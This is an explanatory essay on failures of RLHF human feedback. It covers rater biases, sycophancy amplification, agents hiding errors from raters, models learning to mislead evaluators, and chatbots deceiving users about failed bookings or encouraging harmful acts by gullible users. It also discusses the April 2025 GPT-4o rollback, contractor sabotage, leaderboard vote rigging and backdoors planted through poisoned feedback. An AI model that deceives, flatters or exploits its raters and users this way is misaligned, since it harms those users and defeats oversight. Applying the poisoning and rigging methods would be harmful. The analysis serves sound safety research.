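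The size of these effects depends on the task. In *SocialArena*, where raters used detailed criteria to judge short role-play pieces, the longer answer won only 51.05% of comparisons. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that structured formatting was common in votes from general chatbot arenas (above 60%) but much less so in PRISM (below 30%), which focuses on questions about values. A reward model trained on arena votes therefore has more opportunity to learn to favor headings and lists.

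### Order, fatigue and working conditions

An option's position can also affect the choice. Wu describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to compare four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The effect in *SocialArena* was much smaller, with 43.63% of votes for the second option and 39.23% for the first. Companies can fairly easily turn this bias into noise by randomising the order.

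Earlier questions on a rating form can also influence how people answer later ones. When Hosking and colleagues asked people to check for a list of errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed those errors more closely than scores from people who hadn't seen the list. Randomising the order of the chatbot answers doesn't remove this effect, because everyone who fills in the same form sees the same earlier questions.

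Tiredness and stress could have a similar effect on many raters at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, define a "rater state shift" as a sustained change in someone's mood, attention or self-control during rating work. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer immediately comforting answers over ones that move on to advice, especially when the user is in distress.

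If 20% of judgements come from raters in this state, and it raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall chance rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53%, for example, corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12. Training can enlarge this shift. The ideal solution to the training problem multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If λ is 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of 3.3.

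More labels from people in the same conditions would not remove the shift. Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure, because the raters' answers are not independent. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48 independent raters.

These numbers are illustrative rather than measured. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from preference raters. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who repeatedly view violent and abusive material, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

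A company that records timestamps and raters' identities could test the idea by checking whether individual raters' choices change during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. If their choices stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, chatbot version and instructions, that would count against the idea. A change would be harder to interpret, because boredom or practice might also cause it.

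### What agreement between raters can show

One possible check for these problems is how often raters agree. In Wu's experiment, participants made the same choice as the existing HH-RLHF label in 56.1% of comparisons, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Wu also cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the original raters. Agreement also varies with the question. Using a measure that corrects for chance, Hosking and colleagues found agreement of 0.64 on whether an answer contained a factual error and 0.94 on whether it refused a reasonable request.

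Like the agreement rates that Casper and colleagues report, an agreement rate of 63% could reflect either mistakes or different values. It would result if raters with the same values each made a mistake on about a quarter of pairs, or if nobody made mistakes but about a quarter of people preferred the other kind of answer. In the second case, adding raters would only make a majority vote more likely to overrule the minority.

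Wu infers from the 63% agreement that HH-RLHF contains 10% to 15% noise. If both sides had the same values and made independent mistakes at that rate, they would agree on about 75% to 82% of pairs. This much noise therefore can't explain all the disagreement without another assumption.

Asking the same raters again would help to distinguish random mistakes from differences in values. Raters who make random mistakes on a quarter of pairs would repeat their earlier choice only 63% of the time, while raters with settled but different values would repeat it every time. Even so, a consistent rater may have misunderstood the question or be responding to the length of the answers.

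High agreement between raters can also be misleading. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in only 2.2% of the authoritative-sounding answers in Hosking and colleagues' study. If each rater marked errors at that rate, any two would agree on at least 95% of the answers, yet both would miss most of the errors that the researchers found.

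## Can the system being trained mislead its raters?

Raters can favour long or confident answers before any training starts. Training can then add to their errors, because the policy produces the work they judge. It can win more approval by doing better work or by changing what raters believe about the work. For example, a kitchen robot could put dirty pans away in a cupboard that the rater never opens. It could learn to do this without any intention to deceive if hiding the pans earned higher ratings.

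### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it more broadly as exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of improving the answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a narrower definition, agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, which is easier to measure.

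Their analysis shows how training can enlarge a small bias. Suppose a user has a fact wrong, and the model initially agrees half of the time and corrects the user the other half. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. If λ, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, is again 0.1, the reward difference and the new odds of agreeing are

ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

exp(0.20 / 0.1) = 7.4

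so the model now agrees 88% of the time. The starting point matters too. A model that agreed with the false claim only 1% of the time before training would end up at about 7%.

Agreeing answers can also win most comparisons without earning a higher average reward. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is lower because the large loss in one pair outweighs the small gains in the other nine. Mild optimisation would then make the model slightly less sycophantic. Strong optimisation could still make it more sycophantic if a few agreeing answers earn exceptionally high rewards.

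Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour sycophantic answers, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common as n grew. It made sycophancy rarer on the other prompts, which were the majority, so optimisation doesn't always increase sycophancy.

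This experiment tested only reward models. For evidence about the raters behind them, Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness. Raters might find agreement kinder, or might share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes cause much of this bias, it should be strongest when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, but this is still a conjecture.

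Engineers could subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the shift exactly. But they would need a program that reliably recognises such answers, and the system might learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

Sycophancy can also undermine human checks on a finished system. If a user asks "are you sure?" and the model changes its answer, the user can't tell whether it has corrected an error or just given in. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that RLHF teaches models to treat a human challenge as evidence that their answer was wrong. The researchers inferred this from the models' behaviour and could not look inside the models to confirm it.

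### When raters see only part of the work

A rater can read all of a chatbot's answer, but an agent that runs commands or searches the web does much of its work where the rater can't see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares attempts by their expected value under that belief. In this model, standard RLHF learns how good an attempt looks to the rater.

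In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose, with simplified numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because it is harder to fix. If the log contains no message about the installation, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, which is worth 0. The rater therefore values a log with no message at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

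| Agent's policy | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 3 | 3 |
| Hide errors | 2 | 4.4 |

Training on this rater's comparisons would favour hiding errors. The rater would prefer a log that shows errors only if they thought that more than two-thirds of logs with no visible errors concealed a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent does worse at the task to make a good impression. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message, a suspicious rater may assume the agent did nothing. The agent can then earn a better rating by printing a long log that the rater would rather not read.

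Their main theorem says that at least one of these problems must appear whenever the policy that looks best is not the best one. It assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Let J be a policy's true expected return and J_obs its expected return as the rater sees it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates its attempts, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. Then

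J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger. This means that E⁺ is higher (deceptive inflation), E⁻ is lower (overjustification), or both. The theorem doesn't show how often the two policies differ, which depends on the task and on what raters believe.

A learner that knew the rater's beliefs could correct for them. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the rater's limited view found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction can't recover information missing from the ratings. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the learner can't infer from the ratings how much the rater would object to the suppression. Outside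 a simulation, engineers would also have to find out what each rater believes.

Another remedy is to show raters simulated consequences of what the system did before they judge it, as *RLHS* (2025) does. The paper proves that as a noisily rational rater sees further ahead, their comparisons come arbitrarily close to those of a fully informed rater. In practice, this would help only as far as the simulated consequences resemble the real ones.

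### The dispute over misled raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can mislead human raters, using models with about 7 billion parameters that are now well out of date. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

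For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that the students relied on such checks.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
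|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. For the first row, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) puts the change at −1.8 points. The evaluators spent no less time on the trained models' outputs, but the reading model's invented evidence had become more convincing, and the wrong programs were harder to read and better at passing the evaluators' tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

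In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reading experiment gave the model little chance to learn correct answers. During training, the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which left about 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models never received the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

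They then restored the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and step-by-step reasoning but cut the stories again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or the prompting as well as on the missing text.

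Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They argue that cutting text is common where computing power is limited, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. On this reading, the experiment is an extreme case of the problem Lang and colleagues describe, because a reward model without the story can't check an answer against it but can still reward a convincing argument.

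The reading experiment still shows that training can produce answers that mislead real people, but it is poor evidence that a well-built system would, because correct answers also earned more reward once the missing text was restored. The programming result is more secure. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

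*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In one of the paper's benchmarks, four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading with literally true statements).

### Users who rate their own conversations

A chatbot in training usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. This limit doesn't apply when users give the ratings, because the conversation contains clues about them.

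Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used language models to simulate users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In most experiments, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

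In another task, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Because it treated the two groups differently, feedback from the other 98% didn't prevent the harmful responses. This behavior is also easy to miss. A random sample of 50 conversations would include none of the 2% about 36% of the time, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model.

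The remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the false booking confirmations, but the chatbot then steered more users away from booking.

The researchers' prompts determined what the simulated users liked, so the study can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues did not test real users because of the cost and ethical problems. The study does show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a small group of such users if one exists. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour. Chandna and colleagues, including Carroll, accept that optimising for user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

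### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented commercial case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

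OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

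OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the reward weights or an experiment that left out the thumbs data. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can release a sycophantic model by accident, but weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed.

The checks before release had similar weaknesses to the training. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's other tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

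Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first account, OpenAI had said it was revising how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This change might catch advice that users come to regret, but not answers that they never learn are false.

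## Who gains from giving false feedback, and has it happened?

The users who approved of the flattering version of GPT-4o were presumably sincere. Other people can gain from giving feedback they don't believe, either by collecting a rater's pay without doing the work or by changing how the trained system behaves.

Preventing false feedback requires treating raters who want money differently from those who want to change the model. Raters who want money don't care which errors end up in the data and will rate honestly if that is the easiest way to keep the income, so better pay could win them over. Better pay gives raters who want to change the model no reason to stop, and they might even do the work for free. They choose particular errors and may rate everything else carefully to avoid suspicion.

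| Motive | What the person gains | Access needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for less work | The same income for less time or effort | A job as a paid rater | Admissions by several workers, reports of dismissals |
| Sabotage | The satisfaction of making a system worse | A rating job, or a user account if the company trains on users' ratings | One anonymous admission |
| A better place in a ranking | Publicity for a model | A public voting site and a way to recognise the model's answers | Simulations |
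| Commercial promotion | A chatbot that recommends a product | Ratings on questions where the product could come up | Argument |
| Political influence | Answers that favour one's own side | Ratings on political questions | Argument |

### Contractors who let a chatbot do the work

AI companies often hire raters through suppliers. One supplier, Mercor, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its competitor Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates, according to an article on the website beSpacific.

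In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, who stayed anonymous because they weren't allowed to speak to the press. Two said that people had lost work for this reason. One said that contractors used AI "all the time" and that reviewers had caught "tons" of them in a group of thousands. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

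Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the story, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

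The interviews, the documents and Mercor's reply all suggest that this happens, but none shows how often. One document indicates that the projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, so "tons" could mean a tiny or a large fraction of them.

Dismissals probably understate the problem, especially for comparisons. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, but the first two appear only in written comments. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, waits a minute and clicks on that one leaves no text to inspect.

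A chatbot's verdict may be right, but the company counts it as an independent human judgement when it may share the faults of the model in training. Cox (2026) had revealed a week earlier, in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, that people read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. Part of their job is to check that ChatGPT's replies are not too sycophantic, and a contractor defeats the purpose of this check by passing it to another sycophantic chatbot.

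The magazine New Scientist had found the same practice in June 2026, in interviews that HuffPost Greece relayed. A worker called Alice in the story said it was very widespread and only careless people got caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another, Bob, used AI against the rules before his employer promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban. A third, Carol, uses one language model to help write training scenarios and another to help produce the accompanying files. Some of this work is writing rather than rating, so the interviews are less direct evidence about preference comparisons.

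One worry about this practice is model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated material become drastically worse. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that this is a worst case and probably isn't happening, because even 10% human data is enough to prevent it. Even without collapse, a set of comparisons in which people made just 10% of the choices would be a poor record of what people prefer.

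### Does poor pay lead to poor ratings?

Alice blamed the employers. She said companies wanting good data should offer good contracts, but they pay struggling people starvation wages and drop them without warning when a project ends.

Pay varies widely. Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, advertises $30 to $50 an hour for specialists, while another subsidiary, Remotasks, pays around one US cent for tasks that can take hours, according to an AFP news article that Casilli reproduces in *New Report by AFP*. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found Outlier job advertisements in the UK that offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour. But in Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who checks AI-generated videos and prompts for Meta says the job gives him the financial stability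 to keep freelancing.

Advertised rates can also overstate what people earn. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend who wrote mathematics questions for Outlier and corrected a model's reasoning. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half of the tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25. Outlier paid nothing for the two hours of initial training, or for questions that the model answered correctly too quickly. If the friend spent equal time on the two kinds of task, and a third of the hours spent writing questions went unpaid, the average would be about $29 an hour. Outlier later closed the friend's account for an alleged violation, without giving details.

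Under rules like these, someone who has spent an hour on a question and will earn nothing if the model gets it right has a reason to report a nonexistent mistake in the model's reasoning. circe doesn't suggest that the friend did this, and other mathematicians had to approve each question.

The timing of payment also affects raters' incentives. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, US crowdsourcing platforms generally pay when a worker submits a task, which rewards speed, while Chinese platforms often pay only after checking the work against a preset standard. Checking discourages random clicking, but it also rewards raters for giving answers the checker is likely to approve, which may differ from what they think. Workers also go unpaid for hours of work that the platform rejects.

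Insecure contracts weaken the threat of dismissal. Suppose a task pays $5 and takes ten minutes to do honestly, or two minutes with a chatbot. The shortcut saves eight minutes, worth $4 at the honest rate of $30 an hour. If the employer catches one shortcut in a hundred, a rater gains on average by cheating unless dismissal would cost them more than $400, or about 13 hours' pay. A rater who expects months of work would lose more than that, but one whose project may end tonight would not. A rater paid by the hour would gain free time instead, as long as nobody noticed how quickly they had finished.

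But insecurity can also make people try harder to avoid mistakes. Carol said she first used AI to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, it was easier to put everything through a language model. A stricter threat of dismissal might have made her more likely to start using AI.

Some errors come from exhaustion rather than a wish to cheat. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes an article from The Verge and New York Magazine about workers whose long-awaited tasks arrived one evening. Nobody could tell them how long the tasks would last or whether they could go to bed, so they swapped tips on staying awake. Workers this tired could give careless ratings even if they all wanted to do the job properly.

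Poor conditions could plausibly lead to poor ratings, but the evidence is mainly workers' explanations of their own behaviour, and people who have broken a rule have a reason to blame their employer. A comparison of the accuracy of similar raters on different pay and contracts would be more convincing. Low pay may not be the whole explanation. IBTimes Australia mentions rates above $50 an hour on some assignments connected with Project Lily, though it isn't clear what the dismissed contractors earned. The one who shared the termination letter complained that the work gave them no joy or sense of contributing to society.

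Mercor says that people it hired for their expertise and judgement broke their contracts. Both this and the workers' account can be true, because a company can enforce a rule strictly while its contracts give people reasons to break it.

### Picking the worst answer on purpose

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. The contractor said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", a remark that IBTimes Australia also quotes.

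Someone who only wanted the money might also choose at random to save effort. But choosing the worst answer takes about as much reading as choosing the best one, so laziness doesn't explain why the contractor did that. The contractor is therefore a documented example of a rater who wanted to change the model, though they were also paid.

This is only one anonymous person's account, and it doesn't show that anyone sabotaged an OpenAI model in particular. The contractor also doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too. The effect depends partly on how many people rate each pair of answers. Several honest raters can outvote a saboteur, but if the saboteur is the only person who rates a pair, the wrong choice goes into the data.

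Many raters could have a similar grievance, because they are helping to build systems that may take over their occupations. But a grievance doesn't have to lead to sabotage. The ADM+S Centre quotes one worker who reasons that someone else would take the money if they didn't, and that AI will eventually replace them anyway.

### Votes for a place in a ranking

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask a question, vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and then see which models wrote them. The site ranks the models by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a high rank brings substantial promotional benefits. A developer therefore has a reason to vote for its own model regardless of which answer is better.

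A developer that wants to vote for its own model on a leaderboard has to recognise the model before voting. Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that an outsider could do this with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models they tested. The developer would find it even easier, because it could keep a record of its model's answers and look for a match.

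Huang and colleagues then used past votes to simulate how many false votes it would take to change the ranking. Most of an attacker's conversations with the site would be wasted because the target model rarely appears.

| Change in rank | False votes | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Each useful vote takes about 65 conversations. Someone having 100 conversations a day would need more than five years to move a model from fifth place to first, so an attacker would need software or many helpers. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack on Chatbot Arena would cost about $440 if the site had no defences, but it has always had some.

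Min and colleagues simulated adding 20,000 new votes to about 1.7 million past ones. The target model rose about four places on average when the attacker voted only for it, and about ten when the attacker also voted in comparisons between other models to help it. Up to 100,000 votes from other users at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place on average.

The two studies count votes differently. Min's team counts every battle between two models that the attacker takes part in, and each battle corresponds to a conversation in the table above. By that count, the results are similar. Moving a model four places took 20,000 battles in one study and 24,000 in the other, where the model was near the bottom of the ranking.

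Both teams worked offline to avoid contaminating the real votes, and both warned Chatbot Arena's operator in 2024. In Huang and colleagues' paper, the operator said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. It already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. It then worked with the researchers on further defences, including a login and a test to tell people from programs. The studies show that the attack was possible in principle on the leaderboard at that time, but not that anyone had carried it out.

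False votes on Chatbot Arena could also affect training. In Wen and colleagues' experiment on misleading answers, one of the reward models was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. A developer that cheated to improve its rank could therefore unintentionally distort someone else's model.

### Commercial and political influence

A hotel chain might want a chatbot to recommend its hotels, and a political party might want it to describe a tax policy favourably. Each would need to rate answers on its own subject. A contractor generally has to rate whatever the supplier assigns and might wait months for a question about hotels, whereas an ordinary user can ask about hotels as often as they like and give a thumbs-up whenever the chain appears. Where a company trains on such ratings, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update, a user account could in principle be enough to influence the model. The effect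 would depend on how much weight the company gives to each user.

A few active people can have a lot of influence if most users rarely respond, as happened with Cobot. Cobot had a separate policy for each user, which limited how much the most active user could affect the others. A system with a single policy for everyone would lack that protection.

People who write the instructions for raters could alter thousands of ratings at once by changing the definition of a neutral answer, even if every rater were honest.

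Political influence is also hard to distinguish from sincere disagreement. A rater who marks down an answer about tax because they find it slanted is doing the job, even if most people would disagree. The rater is misreporting strategically only if they mark the answer lower than they think it deserves. Sincere and strategic ratings can look identical, so a company would need to know what the rater thinks to tell them apart.

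The case that people distort feedback for commercial or political ends currently rests on motive and opportunity. None of the workers in Cox's story or the New Scientist interviews described doing it. But this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the people involved would have more to lose by talking than an underpaid worker who anonymously admits to a shortcut. A company that had bought favourable ratings would risk its reputation and any advantage the ratings had given it.

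## How much false feedback does it take to change a system?

The contractor doubted that choosing the worst answer made much difference. That is roughly right if a saboteur spreads false ratings across all subjects, but it can be badly wrong if the saboteur concentrates them on one subject, where there may be few honest ratings to outweigh the false ones.

### The arithmetic of random flips

Suppose honest raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, and mistakes or sabotage flip a random share e of the labels. The data will then favour A with probability

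P′ = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e

If P is 0.9 and e is 0.2, P′ is 0.74. Rearranging the formula gives

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½)

so random flips shrink every majority by the same factor. A stays ahead until e reaches one half, when every pair looks like a tie. If e is higher still, the data favour the worse answer.

If one contractor among 300 equally busy raters always picked the worse answer, they would flip 0.33% of the labels. A preference of 0.9 would then appear as 0.897. A contractor who clicked at random would do half as much damage, because half of their clicks would match an honest rater's choice.

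Collecting more comparisons can make up for random flips, but the number needed grows quickly as flips become more common. If each comparison is flipped with probability e and two answers are nearly even, finding the better one takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as it would without flips. That is 2.8 times as many if e is 0.2, and 25 times as many if e is 0.4.

The reward differences stay too small however much data there is, as with the rater who clicked at random on half of the pairs. The table shows the Bradley-Terry formula applied to three pairs of answers, before and after flipping 20% of the labels.

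| Honest preference for A | Reward difference | Preference after flips | Reward difference after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |

The flips shrink score differences most where raters' preferences are clearest, so engineers can't compensate just by weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, as they could if every difference shrank in proportion. An answer that 99% of raters reject originally scores far below one that 90% reject, but after the flips the two score almost the same. This matters most for safety, where the worst answers need to stand out from the poor ones.

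### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu randomly flipped labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons, and trained reward models on the altered data. Wu measured the signal as the average gap in reward between the answers people had chosen and those they had rejected. Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved this gap for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters required 32.6%. These flips were in addition to any errors already in the dataset.

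Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but two models are too few to establish this, especially as they also differed in architecture and training settings. Another reason for caution is that the larger model's figure must partly reflect how the model was trained, as well as how much information the labels still held. A reward model that fitted the labels exactly would lose at least half of its gap by the time 25% of them were flipped, because 1 − 2e is then one half, and the larger model's figure is above that limit.

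Accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, fell only slightly. It measures how often the model ranks a new pair of answers the way the original rater did. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped. A small drop is mathematically expected, because moderate flipping leaves the order of most pairs unchanged.

Even so, with 10% of the labels flipped, the model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Given the small drop in accuracy, about 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. A company that tracked only accuracy would miss nearly all of these changes. Some of them may be harmless, because two models trained on the same clean data would also disagree about some close pairs.

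Wu then used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption increased and vanished at 50%, as expected, because labels with half of them flipped at random contain no information about which answer is better. The model trained on those labels gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, which is also unsurprising because the highest of 64 scores will usually be higher than the highest of eight.

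The model trained on pure noise still tended to give longer answers higher scores. When labels carry no useful information, a reward model may score answers by surface features instead of becoming neutral, and training a policy on it would then push the policy in a direction that no rater chose.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the clearest cases or the closest calls. Flipping the clearest cases left the signal largely intact, while flipping the closest calls nearly destroyed it in both models. The smaller model ranked 23% of test pairs differently when the clearest cases were flipped and 40% when the closest calls were.

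This is worrying because honest raters are most likely to make mistakes on close calls. But Wu reversed every close call in the chosen group. A rater who guesses between two answers will be right about half the time, so ordinary uncertainty should do less harm than the reversals in this test.

### Errors aimed at one subject

In the formula, e is best read as the share of false labels among comparisons that the reward model treats as similar. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 comparisons includes 200 about hotels in one town, and a hotel owner adds 300 false ones. These make up only 0.3% of the data but 60% of the comparisons on that subject, which is enough to reverse the ranking there. Accuracy on the whole dataset would barely change.

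The trigger phrase in Casper and colleagues' example is an extreme case of this, because honest raters never use it, so the attacker supplies all of the feedback about it. Researchers call behaviour that appears only in response to such a trigger a backdoor.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious rater who writes some of the prompts and labels the answers. The attacker wants a chatbot that refuses harmful requests unless they include a secret phrase. The researchers altered part of Anthropic's harmlessness data and trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. These are the results for the smaller model.

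| Share of comparisons altered | Reward model's accuracy without the phrase | Accuracy with the phrase | Backdoor in the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

Altering 0.5% of the data, or about 200 comparisons, was enough to make the reward model score the harmful answer higher than the safer one more than half the time when the phrase was present. Without the phrase, the model's accuracy (how often it scored the safer answer higher) stayed the same, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

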